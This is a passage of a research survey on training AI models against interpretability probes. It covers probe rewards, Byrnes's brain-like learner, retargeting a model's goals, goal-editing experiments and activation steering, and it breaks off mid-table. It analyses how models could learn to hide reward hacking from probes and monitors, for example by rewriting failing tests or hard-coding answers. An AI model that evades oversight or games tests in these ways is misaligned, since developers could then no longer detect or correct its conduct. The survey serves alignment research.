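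He is more worried about methods that regularly retrain the probe, for instance every 100 steps. If the probe stays fixed, a model that learns to evade it may still represent the concept in a form that a new probe could find after training. Regular retraining puts pressure on the model to avoid every form that a probe can read, so it might end up with representations that defeat many tools at once. Unfortunately, he adds, retraining would probably also make the method more effective, so developers would be tempted to do it. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* cites an experiment in which periodic retraining made little difference to how honest the models became. That result gives developers less reason to retrain, but it doesn't show how much retraining damages other tools.

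The harm to later audits also depends on what the training targets. Nanda guesses that using internals to improve a model's coding style, or its fit with a user's language and culture, would do much less harm than using them to make the model safe. He places penalising reward hacking in between, and thinks it might make deception in general harder to detect.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) reproduces an exchange between Nanda and a critic, Bronson Schoen. Schoen replied that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check earlier steps in the causal chain, first the chain of thought and then the activations, whereas one who trains on the activations and sees the bad behaviour disappear has no earlier step to check. He also expected AI companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone had already shown that it teaches concealment, which he considered the wrong way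 round.

Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, which may not all fail at once. If linear probes break, nonlinear ones might still work, and if both break, activation oracles might. He also thought outsiders could easily test whether a technique leads to concealment, and said he would probably assign the work to one of his own students. His answer meets Schoen's first objection only if the tools fail separately. It doesn't meet the second, because a test anyone could run doesn't help if a company deploys the technique before the results arrive.

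### The selection argument

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* offers a way to estimate how much honesty and how much evasion a probe-based reward teaches. Reinforcement learning can only favour rollouts that the model already produces, so what it teaches at the start depends on whether the rollouts that don't trigger the probe are honest or evasive.

Suppose the model writes 32 rollouts and cheats in 16 of them, and the probe catches 95% of the cheats and raises no false alarms. On average it flags 15.2 rollouts and misses 0.8. The unflagged group contains the 16 honest rollouts and those 0.8 missed cheats:

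share of missed cheats = 0.8 ÷ 16.8 ≈ 5%

So an update that favours the unflagged rollouts reinforces honest work 20 times as often as hidden cheating. More generally, according to the post, if 99% of the variation in the probe's score comes from whether the model cheats and 1% from quirks that make the probe fail, training will change the cheating much faster than the quirks, provided both are equally easy to learn.

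Opponents dispute that proviso. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises a calculation by Matt MacDermott in which half of the remaining models are aligned if those that fail a test are discarded, but only 10% are aligned if failure is penalised during training. The second figure is lower because MacDermott assumes that a small change to the weights is enough to fool the test. According to the selection argument, training with a probe in the reward can only reinforce evasion that has already appeared in a rollout, so it can't search for that small change.

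Even so, the 5% miss rate applies only to the first update. Later rates depend on whether the missed cheats have something in common. If the probe misses cheats at random, it will catch nearly all the similar cheats that the model produces later. But the missed cheats might share a style that the probe can't detect, such as presenting a hard-coded answer as a sensible lookup table. The probe would then miss later cheats in that style too, and these would become more common if they earned more reward than honest work.

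The table tracks the missed cheats after the flagged ones are gone. It assumes that cheats always pass the exercise's tests and that each round of training replaces the model's rollouts with copies of the rewarded ones. Real updates are much smaller, so each round represents many real updates.

| Rounds | Misses are chance, honest work passes 80% of the time | Misses share a style, honest work always passes | Misses share a style, honest work passes 80% of the time |
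|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 5% | 6% |
| 5 | about 0% | 5% | 13% |
| 10 | about 0% | 5% | 32% |
| 20 | about 0% | 5% | 81% |

In the last column, the ratio of hidden cheats to honest rollouts grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 each round, and hidden cheats become the majority by round 14. The probe flags nothing in these rounds, so a developer who relied on it would see no sign of cheating.

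The process can also start from a share smaller than 5%. Byrnes acknowledges the problem in a footnote to *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. A reward doesn't directly create a deceptive plan that avoids the alarm, but if such a plan occurs by chance, the reward makes it more frequent. A plan that only partly avoids the alarm might also earn some reward, so training could move towards full evasion in steps.

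The selection argument is therefore strong for short training runs on tasks the model can do honestly, and weak for long runs on tasks where cheating gets more reward. The post cites an experiment on the favourable side, *Steering RL Training*, which gave a model programming problems in which its code could overwrite the function that ran the tests. Its researchers thought developers could easily make the mistake of leaving that function open to overwriting. According to the post, a probe-based reward was very effective against the cheating and slightly reduced the probe's accuracy.

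The post also concedes that the argument probably fails against a superintelligence that reasons about how to subvert the probe. Its author thinks subverting the probe would be hard, and compares it to beating a brain scanner that detects a person's lies with 99.9% accuracy. A commenter objected that a person could try different ways of thinking until the scanner responded weakly. The author replied that a language model receives no reward during a rollout, because the score and the update arrive only afterward. That makes deliberate experiments harder within a single rollout, but doesn't prevent selection across many rollouts.

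### Ranking the designs

The post ranks methods of training on a reading by how much misbehaviour they remove relative to how much interpretability is lost. The table lists them from worst to best.

| Design | How the score can improve while the misbehaviour remains |
|---|---|
| Backpropagate through the probe | Training shifts the activations that the probe reads |
| Use the probe's score as a reward | Training favours text that happens to score well, and the activations may drift as a side effect |
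| Use a reward from a probe on a frozen copy | Training favours text that the probe on the frozen copy misjudges |
| Separate the model's beliefs from its desires, as Byrnes proposes | Training favours evasive plans that the belief system already contains |

The first two designs differ in whether gradients pass through the probe. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* cites a proof that no gradients pass through the probe when standard reinforcement learning uses its score as a reward. The paper concludes that a penalty can make a rollout less likely but doesn't directly teach the model to write the same rollout with different activations. In a network with 2,048 activations per token, backpropagating through a probe that reads every token of a 1,000-token rollout gives about two million values, each indicating how to change one activation to lower the score, while a reward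 gives one number for the whole rollout.

A model trained on a single number from a monitor can still learn to hide its misbehavior from that monitor, as OpenAI's experiment with chains of thought showed. The ranking only compares the designs' risks, so even the least risky design may be unsafe.

Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model prevents drift in the activations, so the model being trained can evade the probe only through its text. McGrath said that in Goodfire's experiments, it was easier for the model to stop hallucinating than to evade the probe. The post's author is unsure how to interpret the frozen copy, so its place in the ranking is partly a guess.

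Using a frozen copy protects the probe but gives up some of the ability to check whether the model acted for the right reasons, which was the original purpose of using interpretability. The copy's activations show how an earlier version of the model responds to the text. Early in training, this is close to what the current model computes. But if the model later acquires a motive that leaves no trace in its text, the probe can't detect it from the frozen copy's activations. This limitation matters little for hallucinations, where the error is in the text, but a great deal for hidden goals.

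### Finding and repairing faulty exercises

The monitor-and-rewind proposal, from a commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, is more cautious because it keeps the measure of reward hacking out of the reward. When the measure rises, the developer halts the run and looks for faulty exercises in the batches where it rose, especially any that the model had been stuck on and now solves. The model's answers to those exercises should reveal the trick. The developer then repairs every exercise with the same fault, builds a classifier for the trick, and checks what else the model has suddenly become able to solve. After these steps, the developer resumes training from a point before the rise.

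In the example with 32 rollouts, a penalty acts only on the 15.2 cheats that the probe flags, and the other 0.8 still earn their reward. Repairing the exercise removes the reward for all 16, so the exercise can no longer reinforce hidden cheating. Rewinding discards whatever the model had learned from the loophole. The probe therefore needs to catch only enough cheats to reveal the fault.

The commenter accepts that a model might still cheat in a way the measure can't detect, but argues that this would happen only by chance, since nothing in training rewards evasion. The commenter is right about evasion, but training still rewards cheating through any loophole the probe doesn't detect. The method also takes more work than a penalty, because someone must trace each rise in the measure to its cause and then repeat part of the run.

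*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists several options between repairing exercises and penalising rollouts, including leaving flagged rollouts out of the update. It favours having a language model describe the misbehaviour at several levels of generality, extracting a principle that covers the whole class, and training the model to follow that principle. The post predicts that this will teach less concealment than a plain penalty, because the principle also covers versions of the misbehaviour the detector would miss.

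## The case for a learner whose rewards cannot alter its beliefs

Steven Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models but thinks their objection depends on how those models learn. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026) argues that the human brain already trains on readings of its own thoughts. The brain can do this, he says, because reward does not directly change the beliefs that supply the readings. He thinks a machine could work the same way, though he says the approach could still fail for other reasons.

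Byrnes wants such a machine because he distrusts rewards that depend only on what an observer can see from outside. *Reward Function Design*, his collection of ideas on the subject, points out that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying. He expects a capable learner to learn to avoid getting caught. To show how people differ, he imagines an all-powerful being that offers his spouse a bubble tea if he lets it secretly destroy a planet of happy aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would find out, because the thought of the aliens suffering is itself unpleasant. An AI that loses reward only when caught would not have that reason to refuse.

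### The evidence from compassion

People can be upset by news that a distant friend is in pain, even though they can't see or hear it. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward responds to what a person believes as well as to what they sense. *Social drives 1* describes a similar case, in which someone realises that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment and feels pleasure at that moment, though nothing outside has changed.

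This is hard to explain because the brain learns its concepts during life. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contains innate circuits and sends out rewards. He roughly estimates that 96% of the brain learns from scratch, a figure cited in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). Genes can build a circuit that responds to a face or a skittering shape, but they can't specify which neurons will come to represent "my friend is in pain", because that varies from one brain to the next.

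In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that small predictors connect a person's thoughts to innate reactions. When a spider appears, an innate circuit detects its movement and triggers alarm. A predictor takes the person's current thoughts as input and learns which ones accompany that alarm. Later, if the person hears that a spider is behind them, the predictor fires and the brainstem reacts much as it would to a visible spider. The predictor is in effect a probe whose labels come from the innate circuit.

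A predictor that kept learning in the usual way would soon undo this. Each time a person thought about an absent friend, the innate circuit would detect nobody, and the resulting error would train the predictor to stop responding. Byrnes suggests that the brain prevents this by updating the predictor only when another person is present. At other times the predictor still fires, but its learning rate is zero, so people do not unlearn compassion when they are alone.

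### Separate updates for beliefs and desires

Byrnes's design has two parts, beliefs and desires. The beliefs form a model of the world, which learns from its prediction errors. The desires score each thought or plan, and reward trains them. In his simplified version, the desires are a weighted sum of the belief system's activations, so they have the same form as a linear probe.

Suppose the belief system represents a plan with two numbers, 2 for the money it would earn and 1 for the harm it would do to a friend. The desires start with a weight of 1 on money and 0 on harm, so the plan scores 2. The reward circuit reads both numbers and subtracts three times the harm from the money, which gives 2 − 3 = −1. The score was therefore 3 too high. An update changes each weight by the learning rate times the error times the matching belief:

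new weight on money = 1 + 0.1 × (−3) × 2 = 0.4

new weight on harm = 0 + 0.1 × (−3) × 1 = −0.3

The plan now scores 0.4 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.5. After many varied plans, the weights approach 1 and −3, so the learner scores plans lower if they harm the friend.

If the same update could also change the beliefs, it could raise the reward more easily by lowering the harm number from 1 to 0. The reward would rise from −1 to 2, but the plan would be just as harmful. In Byrnes's design, that number changes only when it leads to wrong predictions. As he puts it, "the loop doesn't close", because the reading affects the reward but the reward doesn't directly affect what the reading measures.

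A language model has no such division, because pretraining and reinforcement learning adjust the same weights. An update meant to make a model less inclined to deceive can therefore also change how it represents deception. This can happen even when no gradient passes through the probe. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning shifts a model's representations even if the reward contains no probe.

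Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model also keeps the reward from affecting the probe's reading. However, the copy learns nothing new, whereas Byrnes's belief system would keep learning about the world.

| Learner | What the reward updates | Can the reward directly change the activations that the probe reads? | Does the network that the probe reads keep learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with a probe on its own activations | All its weights | Yes | Yes, from reward |
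| Language model with a probe on a frozen copy | The weights of the training copy | No | No |
| Byrnes's learner | The desires | No | Yes, from prediction |

Continued learning can slowly make a detector outdated, because the beliefs it was fitted to may change form as they become more accurate. In Byrnes's account of the brain, meeting people keeps the detector up to date. A developer would need a supply of trustworthy labelled examples to update theirs.

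Byrnes told a commenter that, for this argument, interpretability could mean anything that turns activations into numbers. It could be a linear probe, or a team of researchers who pause the model after every step and study its activations for a week before giving a score.

### The correction of 13 February

Byrnes soon conceded, in the footnote described earlier, that his claim about the loop was too simple. He imagined a learner with a deception detector connected to its reward and two deceptive plans already available in its belief system, Plan A, which sets off the detector, and Plan B, which doesn't.

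Suppose honest work earns a reward of 1, successful deception earns 2, and the alarm subtracts 3 at full strength. Plan A sets off the full alarm and earns −1, so the learner's desires shift away from it. Plan B is a deception the detector misses, so it earns 2. If the learner never tries plan B, honest work remains the best option it knows. If it tries plan B even once, by chance, the reward raises that plan's score and makes the learner more likely to repeat it. The learner now prefers plan B to honest work, even though its beliefs haven't changed and the detector works as before.

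A plan that only partly evades the alarm can also earn more than honest work. If it sets off the alarm at a quarter of full strength, it earns 2 − 0.75 = 1.25.

The original claim still partly holds after the correction, because prediction doesn't push the beliefs towards plan B, and reward can't directly create the plan if the belief system doesn't already contain it. Byrnes therefore still considers the design "much less obviously doomed" than the equivalent for a language model. But this protection probably weakens as the learner becomes more capable. The detailed world model that makes a planner useful also gives it more ways to combine familiar steps into a plan that the detector misjudges.

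The correction also makes Byrnes's learner less different from a language model, since a probe used only as a reward for a language model too can reinforce only evasion that has already occurred. Byrnes's learner still has the advantage that reward can't directly change its representations during training. A developer could therefore expect the detector to keep catching the kinds of deception it caught at the start, as long as the learner's beliefs stayed in a form the detector could read.

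### How desires still reach beliefs

The word "directly" matters because desires can influence beliefs in other ways. *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs* begins with a case where the separation works. People don't keep opening an empty wallet expecting to find it full of cash. Seeing that it is empty corrects the belief, however much they want the money.

But desires determine where a person looks. Someone who would like to believe that a political group is violent can search for news of its violence and read the first 50 stories. The belief system then learns from those stories in the normal way and forms a belief that is sincere but distorted. Desires also affect which questions people think through. An engineer who wants a design to succeed will find it unpleasant to imagine how it might fail, and will tend to stop early.

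Byrnes also thinks the brain treats the feeling that something is good or bad as one more kind of sense data, and uses it when grouping things into categories. For example, a person who likes religion but dislikes Scientology may come to feel that Scientology isn't really a religion. A machine that worked the same way might gradually stop counting a rewarded trick as deception, and a detector that relied on the machine's concept of deception would then miss the trick.

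Compassion shows how far these routes can go. The pain of seeing someone suffer is a reason to help, but also a reason to avoid the sight. *Social drives 1* lists several ways people do this:

- They look away or think about something else.
- They stop seeing the sufferer as a person.
- They come to regard the sufferer as an enemy, or as unimportant.
- They persuade themselves that the sufferer is doing fine.

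An experiment by the psychologist Daryl Cameron and colleagues supports part of this account. According to the University of Iowa's *Study finds empathy related to anticipated emotional effort*, people who expected empathy with a stigmatised person to be exhausting tended to dehumanise that person. The effect disappeared when the researchers suggested that empathy would be inspiring and rewarding. This fits the idea that people avoid thoughts they expect to hurt, though it doesn't show which brain circuits are involved.

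An AI with an internal penalty for harming users could likewise learn not to check whether its plans harm them. The detector would then read the AI's beliefs correctly but find no sign of harm, because the AI never learned about it. Better interpretability wouldn't fix this, since the missing fact isn't in the network.

Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever attend to suffering. He suggests that they enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate, that anxiety can force their attention onto a problem, and that love and other social drives play a part. He also notes that wishful thinking is rare where mistakes are quickly punished. For example, few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they would get wet. A developer could try to copy these safeguards by directing the AI's attention to possible harms or rewarding it for looking for them, but each would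 be another reward that could go wrong.

### Whether the brain's reading is simply robust

A commenter on Byrnes's post offered a different explanation for why compassion survives. People need an accurate idea of what others feel for many purposes, and corrupting it to avoid some distress would interfere with those purposes. If this is right, the separation of beliefs from desires may matter less than the usefulness of the beliefs. Developers could then look for probes that read information a model needs for its tasks. A reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* made a related point. Someone whose training in computer security lets them foresee another person's pain won't unlearn the skill, because they also need it to earn a living.

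Byrnes replied that a learner may keep knowledge because it is useful without keeping its connection to the reward. It could have an accurate model of other people's feelings in a form that the detector doesn't pick up. As a possible human example, he suggested that some autistic people find innate social reactions overwhelming and learn in early childhood to avoid triggering them. They can still work out that someone is angry, but without the immediate reaction that others have. This example is his own conjecture, and the logical point doesn't depend on it.

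### Disputed neuroscience

Byrnes is confident about the two subsystems, the innate detectors and the predictors that learn from them, but he describes his specific circuit for compassion as much newer and "oversimplified at best". Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his division of the brain part of a remarkable synthesis of the research, but even a persuasive synthesis is weaker evidence than an experiment that traces the proposed circuit.

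In Beren Millidge's rival account from 2023, the brain learns to predict its own rewards, and those predictions carry over to another person's pain because it resembles one's own, so empathy needs no special mechanism. Byrnes responds in *Against empathy-by-default* that the resemblance is too weak for this effect to last. We easily learn to feel differently about things that are partly alike, such as tofu and feta, so we should also learn that someone else's stubbed toe doesn't hurt us.

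Psychologists at USC Dornsife found that people came to care more about someone whose happiness had been linked to their own rewards, and kept caring after the rewards stopped. Both accounts allow that learning can shape compassion in this way. But Byrnes expects desires to fade once they no longer predict reward, so the lasting effect fits his account slightly less well. He could answer that the person had come to count as a friend, and that an innate circuit then sustained the caring.

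Another commenter could imagine the brain rewarding itself for the contents of a spatial model, such as an object reaching the right place, but doubted that it has any such system for caring about other minds. If the commenter is right, Byrnes loses his main example of the design. His argument about the updates would still hold, because it depends only on which parts of a learner the reward can change. The human case matters mostly as evidence that a learner built this way can be highly capable and still care about others. Nobody can check this in a machine yet, because the brain-like system Byrnes has in mind has not been invented.

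### Keeping the two apart in a language model

The most direct proposal for existing models is to let internal rewards update only chosen weights. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested doing this with gradient routing, a technique that limits which weights a given piece of training can change. Ordinary training would still update the whole model, while rewards based on a probe would update only the weights responsible for desires.

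In the two-weight network from earlier, this would be easy. If the probe reads h, the activation between the two weights, and the reward can change only the second weight, the reward can't alter the reading for a given input. But a language model has many layers, and a change in an early layer affects the activations in every later one, so the probe would have to read activations that come before all the weights the reward can change. Even then, the model's output becomes part of its next input, so altered desires would soon change what the protected weights process.

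The commenter acknowledged that language models may not have separate weights for desires, and that nobody knows how to create them without making a model less competitive. Developers might have to impose this separation during pretraining, or they might be able to find it afterwards with interpretability tools. Even with separate weights, training might still defeat the probe indirectly.

Other commenters proposed ways around the problem. One suggested training the model on texts that encourage honesty whenever a probe detects that it is lying, hoping to change its desires without having to locate them. But the texts could change its representations too. Another suggested rebuilding the probe from labelled examples at every step and letting gradients flow through the rebuilding. Rotating the representation would then not defeat the probe, because the probe would rotate with it, but a representation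 that no linear probe can read would still go undetected.

A third commenter described a system that leaves the weights alone and stores what it learns in a written prompt. An automated process revises the prompt in response to reward. At the end of the run, people read the prompt and can accept it, edit it, or change the training set-up and start again. This comes close to the separation Byrnes wants, since reward can't alter the knowledge in the weights. People can also read what the system learned in plain language, as long as they understand the prompt as well as the model does. However, the model can learn only what a prompt can teach it.

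## The case for rewriting a model's goals directly

In Byrnes's learner, rewards gradually move the weight on harm to a friend from 0 towards −3. A developer who could find that weight could set it to −3 directly. The most ambitious hope for interpretability is to do the same in any trained model, by finding where the model represents its goal and replacing that goal with another.

### Retargeting the search

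John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, called this strategy "Just Retarget the Search" in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He had noticed that many complicated proposals for aligning AI also assume excellent interpretability tools, and he argued that developers with such tools could skip the complicated parts.

The plan assumes that a trained model contains a general search process, which takes a goal and returns a plan for reaching it, much as a route planner takes a destination and returns directions. Changing the goal would then leave the planning ability intact. The plan also assumes that human concepts have identifiable counterparts inside the model. This follows from Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many kinds of mind learn roughly the same high-level concepts. Given both assumptions, there are three steps:

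1. Find the model's representation of whatever it should aim for, such as the user's intention.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it aims at that representation.

For example, suppose a coding model considers three ways to deal with a failing test. For each, it predicts how much a grader would approve and how well the result would match what the user wants.

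| Plan | Predicted approval | Predicted match with the user's intention |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the test so that it passes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fix the bug | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Ask the user a question | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Suppose a coding model searches for the action that it predicts will get the most approval, and so it rewrites a failing test instead of fixing the bug. If developers retarget the same search to maximise a different predicted outcome, such as whether the code works, the model fixes the bug. Its predictions about each action stay the same, and only the outcome that it maximises changes.

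When developers train a model on its behaviour, they have to infer which goal it learned. Retargeting would let them set the goal directly, and the model would have no training signal to game because no reward depends on the edit. Wentworth concludes that this would eliminate the problem of inner alignment, which is getting a model to have the goal its developers chose. Developers would still have to solve outer alignment, which is choosing a good goal.

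He concedes that developers would probably have to retarget the model regularly during training, even while the search was only partly formed, to keep a misaligned AI from emerging before they intervened. This makes the benefit less clear, because training would go on rewarding behaviour between edits. In the example, the retargeted search gives up 0.1 of approval every time it fixes the bug, so gradient descent would tend to push the goal back towards approval.

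### Write access to motivations

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that direct control of a capable AI's goals would be very valuable because the AI may at some point get a real opportunity to seize power, and nobody can safely test beforehand whether it would refuse. Developers can only observe it in safe situations and predict from those. He uses "read access" for the ability to see an AI's motivations without inferring them from its behaviour, and "write access" for the ability to set them directly. A developer with only read access could discover that a model was scheming but be unable to stop it.

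Carlsmith doesn't think anyone knows how to get write access to a model's goals. He thinks existing plans mostly depend on hoped-for breakthroughs or help from AIs, and don't set out steps that developers could carry out with enough resources. One obstacle is that a tool that explains most of a model may miss the part that matters. Another, possibly permanent, is that a superhuman system might think in concepts that people can't understand. He is more optimistic about interpretability research done largely by AI systems, because experiments give feedback that makes the work easier to evaluate.

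Developers might also avoid the problem by building agents that keep their goals in words. Carlsmith compares such an agent to a corporation run on written memos. If several models plan together in readable text, and that text determines what they do, developers can change the goal just by editing the text. However, models' written reasoning is already often an inaccurate account of how they reach their answers. Carlsmith also expects these agents to cost more, or perform worse, than agents whose parts can share information in forms people can't read.

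### Search or heuristics

In a reply to *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that the systems people worry about probably won't contain a search that developers can retarget. Search is inefficient compared with heuristics, the rules of thumb that lead quickly to a good option. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then most of its skill lies in which plans it comes up with. If the coding model had learned to think only of plans that graders approve of, its options might be rewriting the test and hard-coding the expected answers, and retargeting would only change which of those it chose.

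Wentworth answered that many heuristics depend on the environment, not the goal. A standard maze search estimates the distance from each square to the exit by ignoring the walls. If the exit is three squares east and four squares north, the straight-line distance is 5, and the same formula works for any other exit. A general search could generate heuristics like this for each new goal.

Another commenter thought this would rarely be enough, citing the chess program Stockfish. Its search is general, but its methods for judging a position apply only to winning. If someone changed its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, those methods and its precomputed endgames would be useless, and finding replacements would probably take a separate learning process. A retargeted AI might therefore pursue its new goal much less competently than its old one, and lose out to AIs that kept their original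 goals. Defenders replied that an AI general enough to be dangerous must already handle many kinds of goals, and that it could pursue human values well enough, even if inefficiently.

Shah and Wentworth also found that they had been imagining different systems. If the whole model is one search with one fixed goal, gradient descent is likely to fill it with heuristics for that goal. Wentworth had in mind a search that the model calls repeatedly, first on the main problem and then on smaller ones. Developers would change only the outermost call, and the model would still set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained model could work this way and saw no strong reason for retargeting to fail if it did. He still expected real models to be more closely tuned to their training tasks.

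Wentworth's evidence for a general search came from how people plan. A colleague of his could plan for tasks as different as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and resolving neighbours' complaints about a party. But taking on a task is different from acquiring a new ultimate goal. Once the books have shipped, the colleague's own habits, loyalties and interests determine what he does next, and these may not be in one place where someone could overwrite them.

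Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that training can produce an internal planner that nobody designed. Their network played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. For each square, one probe read whether the agent would step onto it later and from which side. Another read whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Together, these readings formed routes, which the network extended forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The network replaced routes that turned out to be blocked, and it improved its plans when the researchers made it wait before moving.

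To test whether the network acted on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and a direction pointing down the long route to the activations for that route's first square. They tested each of the network's three layers separately. When they changed the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of levels. In a second set of levels, it pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. Random vectors of similar size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively.

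This is strong evidence that the network stores a plan and follows it. But the edits changed the agent's route, not its goal, since it still solved the puzzle. The goal also seems to be built into the search, because the search starts from the targets and represents each square by how boxes will cross it. That is closer to Shah's picture of a planner tuned to its task than to a general search with a replaceable goal.

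### Experiments that change the goal

Perales Valdes and Garg (2026), in *Editing the Goal*, changed which task a model carried out. They studied π0.5, which controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction, in simulation. For each goal word, such as "stove", they found the 16 SAE features most specific to it. They left the instruction to pick up the bowl on the stove unchanged, but set the "stove" features to zero and the "wooden cabinet" features to their usual strength. They repeated this edit each time the model chose its next movements, and counted how often the robot completed the wooden cabinet task instead.

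| Original goal → new goal | Rollouts redirected, out of 20 | Redirected with random new features |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl on stove → bowl on cabinet | 20 | 0 |
| Bowl on cabinet → bowl on stove | 8 | 0 |
| Soup → salad dressing | 20 | 0–1 |
| Cream cheese → soup | 19 | 5–14 |
| Ketchup → barbecue sauce | 20 | 0–1 |
| Butter → tomato sauce | 16 | 3–4 |

These results are for edits just after the first of the model's 18 layers. The cream cheese result is weak evidence, because random features often worked too. In three of the other scenes, the edited robot did the new task in every rollout, about as reliably as when it was told to do it, which would be unlikely if the edit had only disrupted the model. The edit from cabinet to stove worked in only 8 rollouts, but using more features for each word raised that to 20. Adding the average difference between the two words' activations, at twice its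 natural size, redirected 8 to 10 rollouts out of 10 without the SAE.

The edits became less effective deeper in the network. Even when Perales Valdes and Garg replaced the goal word's activations entirely, the edit worked only up to layer 6 for an object's location and layer 2 for its identity, counting from 0. Replacing the activations for the whole instruction and the camera images worked up to layer 13, so by the middle of the network the goal is no longer represented only in the goal word's activations.

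An edit this close to the input does roughly what a new instruction would do, but Wentworth wants to replace goals that a model acquired in training, which a new instruction might not change. The robot also acquired tendencies in training. In one set of tasks it succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with no instruction, so the researchers had to choose scenes in which the instruction mattered. Editing a word could hardly have redirected the robot in the other scenes.

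In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model's task was to move through a grid, described in text, to a goal square. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. The researchers suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, so the tendency was weak, but it is an example of a heuristic that persists when the current goal gives no reason for it.

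In the same experiments, the model's goal was easier to read from its activations than to change. A probe on a middle layer located the goal to within two squares on average, even on a 15-by-15 grid. But in preliminary tests, replacing activations in a single layer, at the text positions where the probe worked, did not redirect the model. Its moves changed only when activations were replaced in every layer at once, and only at certain text positions.

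An edit may change a model's behaviour without changing its goal. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) distinguish between changing the state that a model uses in its next calculation and pushing it towards a particular answer. The first is like changing the number in a calculator's memory, and the second is like changing the number on its display. In two settings where steering worked, they replaced the activation in one layer and got less than 2% of the effect of replacing it in all the remaining layers. This suggests that steering had not recreated the state the model normally uses. Similarly, a developer who checked only a retargeted model's behaviour could wrongly believe that its goal had changed.

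Shih and colleagues also trained a model to track a changing value, supervising the intermediate steps, and it developed an editable internal register for the value. When they changed the register, the model applied the next operation to the new value. Developers might be able to train models to keep their goals in a similar register, but they would then need gradient descent to prepare the model for direct editing.

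### Stating the goal in the model's concepts

Even if developers find a place to write the goal, they must still express it in concepts the model has. *alignment targets and the natural abstraction hypothesis* uses the modest goal of keeping at least one human alive. If the model has a concept of a human, the goal is short. If it has only "feathers" and "two-legged", the developers might define a human as a "featherless biped", as Plato did. A plucked chicken would fit that definition, so they would have to exclude chickens, and then anything else that fits. The less a model's concepts resemble ours, the longer the description becomes and the more chances there are for a mistake.

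Wentworth guesses that models are more likely to have a usable concept of "user intention" than of "human values", but says researchers would need to run experiments to find out. He doesn't consider rewriting a model's goals robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because giving it almost the right goal could be fatal. The goal could also lose its intended meaning if the model revised its concepts as it learned.

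A commenter noted that the plan would suit a brain-like learner such as Byrnes's, in which developers could look for concepts in the world model and assign values to them by hand. The developers would have to get through an early period when the learner had not yet formed the right concepts. The AI's own intentions could also be especially hard to locate. Researchers can find a network's concept of a dog by showing it pictures of dogs and seeing which parts respond, but they have no comparable set of inputs for "what I am about to do".

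### Strong tools and weak tools

Shah also objected that retargeting needs very good interpretability tools, while less direct schemes can benefit from poor ones. One such scheme is debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a judge. Even a tool that shows only whether particular neurons are active would let one AI point out that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens. Wentworth agreed that the disagreement depended on this point and on whether models contain a search.

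Retargeting also works only if all three of its steps succeed. If each had an independent 80% chance, the whole plan would work only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Partial success could be worse than none, because finding the search but misidentifying the concept would leave a capable planner with the wrong goal. By contrast, a weak detector that developers use only as a test still removes some misaligned models.

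Wentworth replies that if his assumptions are false, other schemes also face problems. He says interpretability in general may fail if models lack recognisable concepts, and a model without a general search may not be very dangerous. Shah's debate example is a partial answer to the first claim. The second is plausible only if dangerous abilities require general search. If a large collection of heuristics is enough, a model could be dangerous without having a search to retarget.

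Another commenter suggested a use for tools that can find a model's search process and read its goal but can't change that goal. Developers could stop the training run when they saw the wrong goal, adjust the training and start again. If the goal settled early, this would save much of the cost of a full run. A model could still pass the check if the tool misread its goal.

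## Steering and editing a model without gradient training

Changing a language model's tone, or one fact it has stored, is much easier than replacing its goals, which nobody can yet do reliably. A developer finds a direction in the model's activations that represents the tone, or the place where the model stores the fact, and then does some arithmetic on the activations or weights.

### Adding and removing a direction

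Suppose developers want a model to write more formally. They can collect pairs of formal and casual sentences with the same meaning and take the average difference between their activations, as Wu and Tang did for shortcuts. Steering then adds a multiple of that direction, v, to the activations h that the model computes for a token:

h′ = h + av

The number a sets the strength of this change, which developers make in one or more layers every time the model runs. Later layers then compute with h′ instead of h.

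Ablation removes a direction. It takes a direction d of length 1, measures how far h extends along it with the inner product h·d, and subtracts exactly that much:

h′ = h − (h·d)d

The table shows what these operations do to a token with only two activations, h = (3, 4), when the formality direction is d = (0, 1).

| Operation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make more formal | h + 2d | (3, 6) |
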